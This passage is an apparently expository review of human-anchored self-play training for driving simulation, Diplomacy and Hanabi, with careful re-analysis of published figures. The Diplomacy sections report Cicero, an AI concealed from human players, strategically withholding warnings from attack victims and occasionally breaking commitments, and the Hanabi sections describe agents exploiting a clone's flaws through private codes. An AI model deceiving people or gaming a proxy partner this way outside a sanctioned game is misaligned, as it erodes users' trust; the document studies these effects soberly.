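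The gain looks smaller on the other measures. With 30 minutes of human data, total collisions fall by only a quarter, and the agent leaves the road more than twice as often as one trained without it. The share of safe trips is almost unchanged. With 10 minutes of data, total collisions rise, even though at-fault collisions fall.

The anchored agents' slower driving probably explains part of this. They take 64 steps (6.4 seconds) on average to finish a trip, compared with 38 for agents without an anchor. Replayed drivers don't brake, so they can hit a slower car from behind, and these collisions don't count as the agent's fault. Longer trips also give the agent more time to have an accident. Its at-fault collisions per second of driving fall roughly fivefold.

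The imitation model in the last row is the CAT-K version of SMART, which learned from the whole Waymo training set. It has more than twice as many at-fault collisions as the 30-minute agent. Its share of safe trips is also low, but that comparison is less fair because the self-play agents know their destination, while the imitation model predicts movements from the map and past traffic.

### Milder crashes and more human-like trips

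Cornelisse and colleagues also measured the severity of at-fault collisions by the change in the car's speed on impact. The average fell from 2.10 to 1.78 meters per second, and the maximum from 14.80 to 7.36. The share of collisions above 15 miles per hour, where the risk of serious injury rises sharply, fell from 23.3% to 2.0%.

These percentages seem to be based on few collisions. The paper reports 213 at-fault collisions without an anchor and 62 with one, but no whole number out of 213 gives 23.3%, and none out of 62 gives 2.0%. The percentages match 20 out of 86 and 1 out of 51. If those are the real counts, the drop in severe crashes is still large, but the anchored agent's 2.0% comes from a single crash.

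The anchored agents drive more like people in other ways. Their average distance from the recorded driver's position at the same moment fell from 13.3 to 5.6 meters along the direction of travel and from 2.4 to 1.3 meters sideways, so most of the difference is in speed. Because the training discounts later rewards, an agent without an anchor learns to rush to its goal, squeezing through gaps where a person would wait.

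Realism rose from 0.680 to 0.725 with 30 minutes of data and did not improve with more. The imitation model scored 0.755, although it collided more. Cornelisse and colleagues suspect that the quality of the clone limits their agents' realism. SPACeR scored higher than their agents, at 0.741, which is consistent with this explanation, but the two studies used different simulators and actions, so their scores are only loosely comparable.

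### Tests with harder traffic

All of these collision rates come from tests with recorded drivers, who cannot react, so an agent can do well by learning how the recordings behave. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some agents with replayed drivers instead of copies of themselves. Their at-fault collision rate in the replay test was 0.2% to 0.3%, lower than any in the table, but it rose to between 0.8% and 1.2% when they drove among their own copies.

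The researchers therefore added a test in which the other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that keeps a safe gap to the car ahead. They also picked the 200 of 10,000 scenes in which the test car's path crossed other paths most often. The table gives at-fault collision rates in these hard scenes.

| Human driving used | With replayed drivers | With reactive cars |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 3.8% |
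| 10 minutes | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| 30 minutes | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 3 hours | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| 30 hours | 2.1% | 2.2% |

Human data still helps here, but less than in ordinary scenes. Thirty minutes of it reduces at-fault collisions with replayed drivers by a little under half, instead of two thirds. When the other cars react, the agent trained with 3 hours of human data is about as likely to cause a collision as the agent trained without any, given standard errors of about 0.4 points. The agent trained with 30 minutes also completes no more trips safely in these tests than the one without human data (89.0% against 89.3%).

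In these scenes, the imitation model's at-fault collision rate with replayed drivers is 2.7%, level with the 30-minute and 3-hour agents. The paper's statement that its agents keep the same margins over the imitation model is therefore not true of at-fault collisions.

Some of the collisions may be unavoidable, because a replayed car can cut in and leave the agent no room to stop. The reactive cars are also a poor substitute for people, since they follow a fixed path and adjust only their speed. All the driving experiments discussed here were in simulation, with no person driving any of the other cars, so they don't show how real drivers would respond to the agent or whether it would interpret their responses correctly.

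### How much human data is enough

Thirty minutes of driving is about 18,000 recorded actions, roughly 900 times the 20 observations in the grid traffic game. Besides choosing a side, driving involves many other habits, such as how fast to go, how much room to leave and when to yield. The number of observations an agent needs probably depends on how many of these habits the reward doesn't determine, and on how well the agent generalizes from one situation to another. Nobody has a formula for this, and Cornelisse and colleagues list it as an open question.

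The 30-minute figure also leaves out another kind of human data, the recorded scenes that supplied the roads, starting positions and goals for the agents' practice. There were up to 50,000 of these. With the 30-minute clone, the at-fault collision rate was 14% when agents practiced on only 10 scenes and 0.7% when they practiced on 50,000. Such data are cheaper to collect than good recordings of driving, but a small sample of human driving would have done little without them.

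In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent needs recordings from the place where it will drive. Their method, NOMAD, starts with a clone of drivers in one city. The agent then trains by self-play on a map of another city, with a penalty for departing from the clone's behavior. A simple program places cars in the lanes, using rough figures for speed and traffic density, and gives them goals farther along. In the main test, the clone came from Boston, where people drive on the right, and the new city was Singapore, where they drive on the left.

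| Policy tested in Singapore | Reached goal | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Boston clone | 42% | 0.680 |
| Singapore clone | 55% | 0.701 |
| NOMAD, range of good versions | 87–94% | 0.757–0.770 |

Human trajectories scored 0.858 for realism. Agents trained by self-play in Singapore without a clone reached nearly every goal, but their realism stayed between about 0.65 and 0.70. The clone of Boston drivers therefore still helped in Singapore, even though it had learned to drive on the wrong side of the road. Adding 3,200 scenes of human driving from Singapore improved the results only modestly.

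The agents could switch sides because the map includes the direction of traffic in each lane, and their starting positions and goals follow it. A Boston driver who keeps right in Singapore soon meets oncoming cars. So the map determined which side they drove on, and the penalty preserved other habits. Driving on the wrong side was also a small part of the problem. When Wang and colleagues mirrored the Singapore map so that the Boston clone could keep right, its success rate rose by less than two percentage points. Most of NOMAD's improvement came from staying on the road. Failures that involved leaving the road fell from 36.0% to 0.9%.

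Wang and colleagues also paired agents from five separate training runs to test whether the runs had developed incompatible conventions. Cross-play scores matched self-play scores almost exactly. At one stage of training, both success rates were 88.5%. The researchers credit the shared clone and the penalty, but the map may also have helped, because it gives every run the same lane directions. They do not report the same test for agents without a clone.

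When the other cars replayed recorded trips, NOMAD's success rate fell but remained well above the Boston clone's. Wang and colleagues suggest that the agents had learned to merge and yield in ways that rely on the other driver responding. A map contains little about local driving culture, such as how people signal with their horns or let one another in, so an agent would still need to learn those customs from local drivers.

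## Diplomacy: planning for partners who follow human habits to different degrees

DORA, the Diplomacy agent trained without human data, scored only 11% against six copies of SearchBot, an agent built on human games. Even when training starts from a clone of human play, self-play moves the agent away from human habits. The method that worked best in no-press Diplomacy penalizes departures from human play throughout training and plans for opponents who follow human habits to different degrees.

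### Why a human starting point is not enough

DORA trains through self-play. In each position, a policy network proposes plausible actions for all seven players. A planner then looks for an equilibrium of that single turn, using a value network to estimate how good the resulting positions are for each player. The policy network learns to propose the equilibrium's actions, and the value network learns to predict the scores they lead to. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible actions on a turn, so the program also searches for new actions by changing the orders of a few neighboring units at a time.

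DNVI starts from networks trained on human games and runs the same cycle without searching for new actions. In 2021, Bakhtin and colleagues got their best results from a version that kept using the human-trained network to propose actions and stopped training early. One copy of this agent scored 36.3% against six SearchBots but only 3.2% against six copies of DORA. One copy of DORA scored 2.2% against six copies of the agent. The two had apparently reached incompatible equilibria from different starting points.

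When the proposals can change during training, starting from human data helps much less. In their 2022 no-press paper, Bakhtin and colleagues tracked each agent's score during training against six copies of HedgeBot, a human proxy that searches with human-trained networks. They also tracked how well the agent's policy network predicted people's orders in about 630 games kept out of training. Both DORA and DNVI moved away from human play as training went on, and they did far worse on both measures than an agent trained with the penalty. In a varied pool of agents, DNVI averaged 15% and DORA 13%, while the version with fixed proposals reached 20%.

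Starting from human data influences which conventions the agent tries first, but nothing in later training keeps the agent using them, since self-play can reward other conventions just as well.

### Simulated players with different values of λ

piKL-hedge, the search described earlier, uses one λ for all simulated players. A real table may include a beginner who plays by habit and an expert who calculates. DiL-piKL, short for distributional lambda piKL, therefore gives each player a probability distribution over λ. In each round of simulated play, every player draws a value of λ and uses it in piKL-hedge's formula, so each value represents a type of player.

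In the tests, Diplodocus, the agent built on this method, gave equal probability to λ values of 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. For example, suppose the clone makes its usual move 80% of the time and an alternative 20% of the time, and the alternative is worth 0.05 more. The type with λ = 0.1 makes the usual move 71% of the time, the type with λ = 0.01 makes it 3% of the time, and the other two almost never make it. Averaged over the four types, the simulated player makes the usual move 18% of the time.

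A single λ of about 0.017 gives the same 18%. But if the usual move is a blunder that loses 0.5, its probability is about one in a trillion under the single λ and 0.7% under the mixture. People sometimes make terrible moves out of habit, so the mixture is a more believable model.

After the first turn, Diplodocus always chooses its own move with λ = 0.0001, so it follows human habits less closely than an average member of this population. Even if people prefer an action by 1,000 to 1, it gives up at most 0.0001 × ln 1,000, or 0.07 percentage points of score, to take that action. The anchor therefore does little more than break ties between its own moves, and human habits affect its play mainly through its predictions of the other players. On the first turn it uses larger values, including λ = 0.01 for itself, which makes its openings more varied and more like people's.

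The λ assumed for other players and the λ used for the agent's own move are separate settings, which together cover several familiar methods:

| λ assumed for the other players | λ for the agent's own move | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | Very large | The clone |
| Very large | Near zero | A best response to the clone |
| Near zero | Near zero | An equilibrium that ignores human habits |
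| A range of values | Low | Diplodocus |

The original piKL uses one λ for both the agent and its opponents, so it can move between the clone and an ordinary equilibrium but can't reach a best response to the clone. That best response is also risky because it depends on opponents making all the clone's mistakes. If the clone leaves a supply center undefended one time in five but people do so one time in twenty, an attack that works against the clone may fail badly against people. DiL-piKL includes types that would notice the threat and defend.

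### Using the planner during training

For self-play training, Bakhtin and colleagues replaced DORA's equilibrium finder with DiL-piKL and called the result RL-DiL-piKL. The anchor is a clone trained on about 46,000 online games, using only actions by the top half of rated players, and it stays fixed throughout self-play. As in DNVI, the policy and value networks start from human data, but here every plan they learn from includes the penalty. The policy network learns to imitate a randomly drawn type, so it later proposes both habitual and carefully calculated actions.

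The value network changes as well. After each turn, training moves the estimated value V of a position s according to

V(s) ← (1 − α) V(s) + α [r + γ Σ σ(a) V(s′)], summed over the joint actions a,

where r is any immediate reward, s′ is the position that follows, α sets the size of the update and γ discounts later rewards. The planner supplies σ, the probability of each joint action.

In DORA, σ comes from an equilibrium without a penalty, so V estimates a position's value if everyone keeps playing like DORA. V may therefore assign no value to an alliance that depends on a human habit. With DiL-piKL, V estimates the position's value among fairly strong players who keep many human habits.

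A value network trained only on the clone's play has a different problem, because the clone blunders too often. Bakhtin and colleagues give the example of stalemate lines, defensive positions that hold only if the defenders give correct orders. If a line requires correct orders ten turns in a row, players who give them 90% of the time hold it in 35% of games, compared with 90% of games for players who give them 99% of the time. A value network trained on the clone's errors will badly underrate such a position.

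Searching with DiL-piKL worked much better than searching without the penalty when the networks had trained using DiL-piKL, but only about as well when they had learned directly from human games.

Bakhtin and colleagues trained two versions of Diplodocus. Diplodocus-Low practiced with types at λ = 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High with types at 0.01 and 0.1. They also trained BRBot, which learns an approximate best response to the clone. In each of its training games, one player used λ = 0 and the others stayed as close as possible to the clone.

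### Results with agents and with people

The researchers first tested each agent in 1,000 games, filling every seat at random from that agent and a pool of eight others. They then ran a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent, and four agents played 50 games each. The players knew that one of the seven was an AI, but not which one. The ± figures are standard errors.

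| Agent | Average score in the agent pool | Average score with people | Elo rank in the tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 28% ± 1% | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 29% ± 1% | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | 18% ± 1% | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 1% | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The ranks cover the 43 participants, human or AI, who played at least five games. The Elo ratings adjust for opponents' strength and starting country. Both Diplodocus agents had higher average scores than anyone else who played more than two games. One person averaged 35% over two games, and another scored 29% in a single game.

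Diplodocus-High's 27% is about three standard errors above an even share of 14.3%. It leads DORA by 14 points, with a standard error of 5. This is good evidence that the method works much better with people than self-play from scratch does.

The tournament doesn't establish whether Diplodocus is better than the best human players. The person ranked second averaged 25% ± 6% over 13 games, and another averaged 22% ± 3% over 57. The tournament also doesn't establish whether Diplodocus is better than BRBot, since Diplodocus-High's lead of 4 points has a standard error of nearly 6. The evidence that planning for several types beats a best response to the clone comes mostly from the agent pool. That pool favors Diplodocus, because five of the eight agents in it used DiL-piKL. All eight relied on human data in some way.

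The contractor running the tournament also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early. The agents had trained for the intended ending rule, so this may have affected their results, though it's hard to say in which direction.

Three expert players then reviewed games without knowing which agent had played them. Each saw seven games by each agent, one as each country, and no two experts saw the same games. All three chose a Diplodocus agent as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with, but two preferred Diplodocus-Low and one preferred Diplodocus-High. The expert who preferred High called Low "very weak", while one of the others said they would least like to work with High.

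With so few games, the disagreement may come from the particular games each expert saw. The experts agreed more about the other agents. All three criticized how DORA worked with other players, and one thought it misjudged what people were likely to do. BRBot often issued support orders that made little sense to the experts. One noted that it signaled friendship to every rival at once, which gave no rival a reason to believe it.

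### How Cicero uses conversation

In ordinary Diplomacy, players negotiate in private between turns, and nothing binds them to their promises. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, an agent from Meta that plays this version by combining piKL with a language model of 2.7 billion parameters. The team had records of 125,261 online games, of which 40,408 included conversations, with about 12.9 million messages in total.

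Cicero's anchor policy depends on what the players have said. A clone predicts each player's orders from the board, the recent moves and that player's conversation with Cicero. If England agrees to withdraw a fleet, the withdrawal becomes more probable under the anchor policy, and the planner starts from that policy. In one example, Cicero played France and offered England a truce. When England accepted, Cicero predicted with 85% probability that England's fleet would withdraw, and pulled back its own. When England replied with hostility, Cicero predicted an attack with about 90% probability and kept its defenses in place.

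During planning, Cicero uses the anchor and the reward term to predict whether a player will keep a promise, with no separate lie detector. The anchor estimates what people usually do after such a conversation, and the reward term estimates whether keeping the promise would benefit the player. The predicted chance of betrayal rises if the player would benefit enough from breaking the promise. In another version of the truce example, England agreed on condition that France leave two areas undefended. Cicero, playing France, withdrew its fleet but kept its armies in place because the full deal would have left it too exposed.

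Since conversations are private, Cicero makes a separate prediction for each opponent:

1. It computes an anchor for itself and that opponent from their shared conversation.
2. It runs DiL-piKL for the two of them, while a policy from self-play training stands in for the other five players.
3. After doing this for every opponent, it samples 1,000 combinations of their predicted actions. It gives more weight to combinations in which the opponents' actions fit together, since they may have made agreements that Cicero could not see.
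4. It chooses its own action with the largest expected reward plus λ ln τ(a), using λ = 0.003.

Cicero uses a smaller λ for its own action than for its opponents' actions. It gives up at most 1.4 percentage points of expected score for an action that people prefer by 100 to 1. The conversation therefore affects its predictions of other players more than it affects its own choice.

Bakhtin and colleagues trained one clone to predict the actions of all seven players together, because simulating conversations during self-play would have taken too much computation. Suppose Austria and Italy each attack Turkey in half of all games, but nearly always together because they have agreed to. Separate clones for each country would predict both attacks in only a quarter of games, and an attack by just one country in half of them. The joint clone predicts that the two attacks nearly always happen together,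 so its predictions include the effect of an agreement without simulating any messages.

### How plans steer the messages

Cicero's messages also need to fit its plans. Bakhtin and colleagues trained the language model to write a message from the conversation, the board and an *intent*, a set of planned actions for the sender and the recipient. Records of human games don't include intents, so the researchers trained another model to infer them, using only cases where players seemed to be honest about their orders. On a small test set, the inferred actions matched the message 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

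During a game, the planner supplies the intent. Cicero's part of the intent is the action it currently plans to take, so its messages are mostly honest when it sends them. For the recipient's part, it picks the action that is best for Cicero among those the recipient is reasonably likely to take. Cicero plans again whenever it sends or receives a message.

Experts rated messages in 126 situations. They judged 93% consistent with the plan when the model received the intent, 83% when it received only the board and conversation, and 76% when it received only the conversation. In the same three conditions, they rated 37%, 29% and 21% as especially good. Before sending messages, Cicero also runs filters that remove nonsense, contradictions and messages that would lower its expected score, for example by warning a victim of an attack.

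### Forty games in an online league

From August to October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league with five-minute negotiation periods. It sent 5,277 messages and played against 82 people. Its average score was 25.8%, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. It came second among the 19 who had played at least five games.

Cicero scored 25.8%, which is 1.8 times an even share among seven players. The scores in each game add up to 100%, so the other six players must have averaged about 12.4%. Bakhtin and colleagues emphasize that Cicero scored more than twice this human average, but the comparison adds no evidence beyond the 25.8%.

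The players did not know that an AI was in their game, and none detected it during play. The researchers kept it secret because some people in earlier no-press experiments had tried to identify the agent so that they could attack it (*Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, 2022). The results therefore show how well Cicero does with people who treat it as another person, and knowing about the AI could change whom those people trust.

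The league games also don't show how much Cicero's conversation contributed compared with its moves. Its developers acknowledge that it plans messages only around the current turn's actions and does not consider how those messages might affect a relationship later in the game.

### How much the conversation contributed

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how much the messages contributed. They ran 180 games with Cicero in all seven seats, only three of which could send messages. Depending on the game, those three used normal language, exchanged only information about moves, or sent random messages from old games. The best form of communication added an estimated 0.2 supply centers over random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), compared with 2.8 for playing France instead of Russia.

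Useful messages made little difference among copies of Cicero. But copies share a planner and a behavioral clone, so they may have less to explain than strangers do. The experiment doesn't measure how much a person's willingness to help depends on what Cicero writes.

The researchers also ran 24 games with two to four people each and Cicero in the remaining seats. Cicero won 20 of them. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would be expected to win about 14 if everyone played equally well. The average number of centers is more informative, and Cicero finished with more than people did in every country, from 4.1 against 3.9 as Italy to 7.9 against 1.0 as Austria.

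People were more persuasive than Cicero. Before each negotiation, the researchers recorded the moves each player intended to make. They counted a success if the player then changed to a move that someone had suggested. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, and Cicero succeeded in 10.9%. Cicero's good scores in games with people therefore seem to come more from choosing strong moves and predicting what people will do than from persuading them.

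Cicero broke fewer commitments than people did, but people trusted it less. An automatic detector flagged broken commitments in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5% of people's messages to one another. Only about half of the flagged cases were real, so these rates are rough. People marked 14.4% of the messages they received from Cicero as lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other people.

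People also lied to Cicero more often than to each other. The paper reports rates of 3.7% to Cicero and 0.6% to people, but it divides both counts by all the messages people sent. Dividing each count by the messages sent to that kind of recipient gives about 5.3% and 2.0%, a smaller ratio but still a clear difference.

By the end of a game, people's guesses about which opponents were bots had an average F-score of 0.81, where 1 is perfect. This is limited evidence that they could tell bots from humans, because roughly two thirds of their opponents were bots. Calling every opponent a bot would also score about 0.8 on the usual version of this measure.

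Jonathan May, one of the researchers, was harsher in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*, saying that Cicero's messages do not reflect what it is doing. The low rate of broken commitments and the experts' ratings in the original paper suggest that his claim is too strong, although messages can match the planned moves and still do little to build an alliance.

### DipLLM and later language-model players

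*DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) uses a general language model to play no-press Diplomacy. Choosing a whole turn's orders at once is difficult for such a model, because ten units with 26 possible orders each give about 140 trillion combinations. DipLLM instead chooses orders one unit at a time, taking its earlier choices into account.

The training target combines human habits and reward, as piKL does. For a complete set of orders a, the target policy is proportional to

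τ(a)^β exp(Q(a)),

where β sets the influence of the anchor. Xu and colleagues prove that they can split this target into decisions for single units without changing the probability of the complete set. To produce training data, they let DipNet, an older clone of human players, play games. They then ran piKL-hedge with DipNet as the anchor to estimate the reward of each action, and fine-tuned the language model to give more probability to the better ones.

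In a pool of five agents, DipLLM averaged 23.0% and Cicero 20.8%, with standard errors of 0.1 and 0.3 points. DNVI averaged 6.6%, DORA 5.7% and DipNet 1.8%. None of the agents searched before moving, so this tested Cicero's networks without the planner it normally uses. In a separate test, one DipLLM won more than an even share of games against six Ciceros that did search.

Fine-tuning and splitting up the turn were both necessary. Against six copies of DipNet, the full method scored 29.4%, compared with 9.9% without fine-tuning and 0.8% with fine-tuning but without the split.

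Xu and colleagues say that DipLLM used 1.5% of Cicero's training data. They estimated Cicero's total from its use of graphics processors because its developers did not publish the figure. The comparison also seems to leave out the human games used to train DipNet, which DipLLM relies on for its anchor and training positions. The 1.5% figure is therefore rough, but the comparison is reasonable evidence that fine-tuning a language model can greatly reduce the amount of self-play needed.

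Xu and colleagues tested DipLLM against other agents, not people. A human-derived anchor may have kept its play compatible with human habits, but its wins against Cicero don't show that it did.

More recent work has turned to general language models that converse as they play. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) uses a language model to classify negotiation tactics and relates them to success in the game. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) present a system that lets such models play the full game without fine-tuning or a human anchor.

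Written instructions had a large effect on these players. One small model, Mistral-Small, ordered its units to hold 58.9% of the time under the original prompt and 24.1% under a prompt that strongly urged attack. Another, Devstral-Small, went from 3 wins in 10 games to 9 in 10. In the main benchmark, copies of Devstral-Small fill the other six seats, so we can't tell from a high score there whether people would find the model a good ally.

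## Training a partner for human Hanabi players

A Hanabi agent has to predict its human partner and also make moves the partner understands, whereas a Diplomacy agent can benefit from predicting people even if they don't understand its moves. The obvious way to train a Hanabi agent is to have it learn a best response to a clone of human play, but as in Diplomacy, it can learn to rely on errors that the clone makes and people don't.

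### Best responses to a human clone

Carroll and colleagues tested this method in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it for 20 points. The researchers collected about 16 games between people in each of five kitchen layouts, split the games into two halves and trained a clone on each half. The agent trained with one clone and was tested with the other, which stood in for a human. It started training in self-play and gradually switched to playing with the first clone.

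Sixty people then each played all five layouts with one of three agents. In three layouts, the best response to the clone scored higher than both agents trained without human data, and in the other two it scored about as high as the better of them. Its overall lead was statistically significant. In one layout, the self-play agent used only the top pot and waited there for soup while the person was filling the bottom one. The best response had learned to use both pots.

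The same study shows how much such an agent can depend on its clone. A planning program did well with the clone it had planned for but got stuck in loops with the other, even though both clones came from the same pool of human games. Carroll and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning will exploit a clone's unreliable behavior in unfamiliar situations.

In Hanabi, this could produce a private code. Suppose people almost never hint a card that is already useless, so the clone has no sensible response to such a hint and happens to respond by playing its newest card. The agent can then learn to give this hint whenever the clone's newest card is playable. The pair scores points, but a person would not understand the hint.

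In their 2022 paper, Hu and colleagues trained a best response to their BoardGameArena clone without a penalty. It averaged 23.19 points with the clone, while two copies of the clone average only 19.72. They take this high score as a sign that the best response may have overfitted to the clone. The higher score doesn't prove exploitation, since a good player should improve any pair. But their penalized agent scored about the same, 22.99 to 23.34, with much stronger simulated partners that averaged 21.81 to 22.66 among themselves.

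### How piKL3 works

Their alternative, piKL3, uses a penalty in three steps, with a different λ in each.

| Step | Anchor policy | λ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, then imitation | The human clone | Around 1, 2, 5 or 10 | Simulated players of different skill |
| Best-response training | The human clone | 0.1 | A partner for those players |
| Search during play | The trained partner | 2 | The move it actually makes |

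**Simulating players of different skill.** The clone imitates strong players poorly, so Hu and colleagues used piKL search to simulate them better. For each player in each simulated game, the program draws λ from a bell curve centered on 1, 2, 5 or 10. The player then runs the search before every move. A lower λ gives stronger but less typical play, as in the earlier search experiments.

An agent that uses search has to guess its own cards. An exact calculation rules out every hand that would have led its partner to act differently, so one unexpected move can leave no possible hands. piKL3 instead uses a neural network that can still make a reasonable guess when a person makes an unexpected move.

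The researchers generated 250,000 games this way and trained a new network to imitate them. The network receives the center of the player's λ range as an extra input, so it can play at any of the four levels without searching. Playing with itself, it averages 21.81 points at λ = 10 and 22.66 at λ = 1. In the earlier experiments, piKL searched before every move and reached 21.98 and 23.39 at the same values, so the network kept much of the benefit of search.

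This step required a lot of computation. Each game took about five minutes on one graphics processor, and the full set used 500 processors for 42 hours, or about 21,000 processor-hours. Hu and colleagues found that one round was enough. If researchers repeat the step, the original clone remains the anchor, which keeps later generations from drifting from human conventions.

**Training the partner.** The agent then learns a best response to these simulated players, who switch skill level from game to game. It uses Q-learning, a method that estimates the total future reward Q(s, a) for taking action a in situation s. After each action, training moves the estimate toward

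r + γ Q(s′, a′),

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation and γ discounts later rewards. Ordinary Q-learning takes a′ to be the action with the largest Q. piKL3 takes the action with the largest

Q(s′, a′) + λ ln τ(a′ | s′).

The agent also chooses its moves by this rule. The penalty changes which action the agent expects to take next, but Q still measures only game points.

With λ = 0.1, the penalty mainly matters when actions have similar expected scores. If people give one hint 500 times as often as another, the agent gives up at most 0.1 × ln 500, or 0.62 points, to use the common one. It would therefore choose the usual hint over a private code that gains 0.3 points with the simulated players, but not over one that gains a full point. Avoiding such codes also depends on the simulated players having fewer flaws than the original clone.

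**Searching during play.** With real people, the agent will face situations that never came up in training, and its network may choose a terrible move. piKL3 therefore searches again before each move, using 5,000 simulated continuations. The search predicts the person's moves with the network that imitates the simulated players. The anchor is now the trained partner's own policy, so the human clone affects this step only indirectly.

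Suppose the trained partner is 45 times as likely to play a card as to discard it. At λ = 2, search switches to discarding only if playing the card is worse by more than 2 × ln 45, or 7.6 points. If the team has 15 points and one life left, a play with a 60% chance of failing would lose 9 points on average from that risk alone. Search would normally prevent this play but leave most decisions with less at stake to the trained partner.

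### Single games with strangers

Hu and colleagues recruited 56 people through board game forums, social media and advertisements. Each played one game with piKL3, one with the plain best response and one with a human expert, in random order. The experts had each played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. Random usernames hid the players' identities, the platform had no chat, and the agents waited longer before difficult moves so that their speed would not reveal them as agents. A game scored 0 if the players lost all three lives. The ± figures are standard errors.

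| Self-described skill | With human experts | With the plain best response | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers (2) | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 10.00 ± 7.07 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 ± 2.65 | 14.82 ± 2.42 | 14.47 ± 2.63 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.57 ± 2.27 | 19.48 ± 1.64 | 18.52 ± 1.79 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 ± 0.60 | 16.93 ± 2.41 | 19.29 ± 2.14 |
| Everyone (56) | 14.54 ± 1.47 | 16.73 ± 1.27 | 17.18 ± 1.28 |

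The paper concludes that both agents were better partners than human experts for this mixed group. That may be true, but piKL3's lead of 2.6 points has a standard error of about 1.9 if we treat the averages as independent. Each person played with all three partners, so comparing each person's scores across partners could be more precise, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

The experiment provides almost no evidence that piKL3 is better than the plain best response. Beginners and intermediate players scored slightly higher with the plain best response. Most of piKL3's overall lead of 0.45 points comes from a single game by one of the two newcomers. Their average and standard error imply that one scored 20 with piKL3 and the other scored 0. Without the newcomers, the average is 17.44 with piKL3 and 17.35 with the plain best response.

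Self-described experts did better with human experts than with either agent. Hu and colleagues suggest that experts follow a few well-known sets of conventions, and that BoardGameArena has few such players for a clone to learn from. Fukushima and Puphal also found signs of shared conventions among players on hanab.live. Among pairs who had played together at least five times, cards failed 27 percentage points less often than expected from the literal content of the hints. The difference was still 22 points among near-strangers, so these players seem to know most of their shared conventions before they first play together.

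A person may also read meaning into hints when the partner intended none. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) reanalyzed 2,040 games between people and three older rule-based agents. Two of the agents chose hints to prompt particular actions, and the third did not. With all three, people played cards that had a 38% to 41% chance of failing, judging only by the literal content of the hints. Their plays failed 34.4% of the time with the third agent, but only 14.4% with one of the others. Two people made over half of the plays, but the difference also appeared between games by the same person.

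### Repeated games with experts

Hu and colleagues expected piKL3 to have a clearer advantage with strong players, so they ran a second experiment with experts only. Each expert played up to 20 games, alternating between the two agents, and knew which one they were playing with. The experts earned $0.60 per point.

| | Plain best response | piKL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 111 | 113 |
| Average score | 21.21 ± 0.59 | 22.23 ± 0.52 |
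| Perfect games | 22.5% ± 4.0% | 31.9% ± 4.4% |

The paper reports p = 0.097 for the difference in scores and p = 0.058 for perfect games, and calls both results strongly suggestive. A one-point gain is harder near the maximum score of 25 than at lower scores. But the p-values match one-sided tests, which test only whether piKL3 is better. Two-sided tests using the reported standard errors would give about 0.19 and 0.11. These calculations also seem to treat every game as independent, even though the same experts played many of them.

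Both agents scored higher here than in single games with self-described experts. The players may have been stronger, or they may have learned how to work with the agents. Carroll and colleagues noticed people making similar adjustments in Overcooked, for example by keeping out of the way of an agent that always took the same route. A fixed clone cannot adapt to its partner in this way.

Even if piKL3 is better, we can't tell from these experiments how much the penalty contributed. piKL3 had three advantages over the plain best response: stronger training partners, a penalty while learning its best response, and search before each move. Search alone could raise the score by preventing blunders. To measure what the training penalty adds, the researchers would have to test the same agent with λ set to 0 during best-response training. Hu and colleagues ran no such *ablations*, tests that remove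 one component at a time, because of their budget and the difficulty of arranging games with people. Their results suggest that the penalty helped, but don't establish it.

### Building sturdier human proxies

In 2025, Dizdarević and colleagues introduced the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge, which lets researchers compare Hanabi agents without recruiting people. Entrants' agents play with hidden human proxies, which are models trained on 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live. There are two proxies for two-player games and two for three-player games.

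Plain clones of these players were too fragile to make good test partners, especially in three-player games, so the researchers trained each clone further in self-play. They used the same penalized loss as human-regularized PPO for driving, with λ set to 0.3 and 0.2 for the two-player proxies and to 0.1 and 0.15 for the three-player ones.

| Proxy | Self-play score | Gain over its clone | Zero-score games, clone | Zero-score games, proxy |
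|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player, first | 22.55 | 3.0 | 11.42% | 0.10% |
| Two-player, second | 22.97 | 4.0 | 17.70% | 0.04% |
| Three-player, first | 20.88 | 15.7 | 75.82% | 0.34% |
| Three-player, second | 21.21 | 13.9 | 66.02% | 0.20% |

Zero-score games fell to an average of 0.27% across the two three-player proxies. In exchange, the proxies' accuracy at predicting unseen human moves fell from 67% to 63% with two players, and from 51% to 44% with three. Some of this loss may come from the proxies no longer making human mistakes, but it's impossible to tell how much from the accuracy figures.

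Dizdarević and colleagues tested the penalty directly, which the piKL3 experiments did not do. They repeated the training of one three-player proxy with λ = 0 and everything else unchanged. The resulting agent averaged 3.99 points with copies of itself and only 6.93 with the proxies. The original clone also played poorly with copies of itself, but scored 18.92 with the proxies. The agent trained without the penalty had evidently lost conventions that the clone used, but its training had not converged, so weak play also contributed to its low scores.

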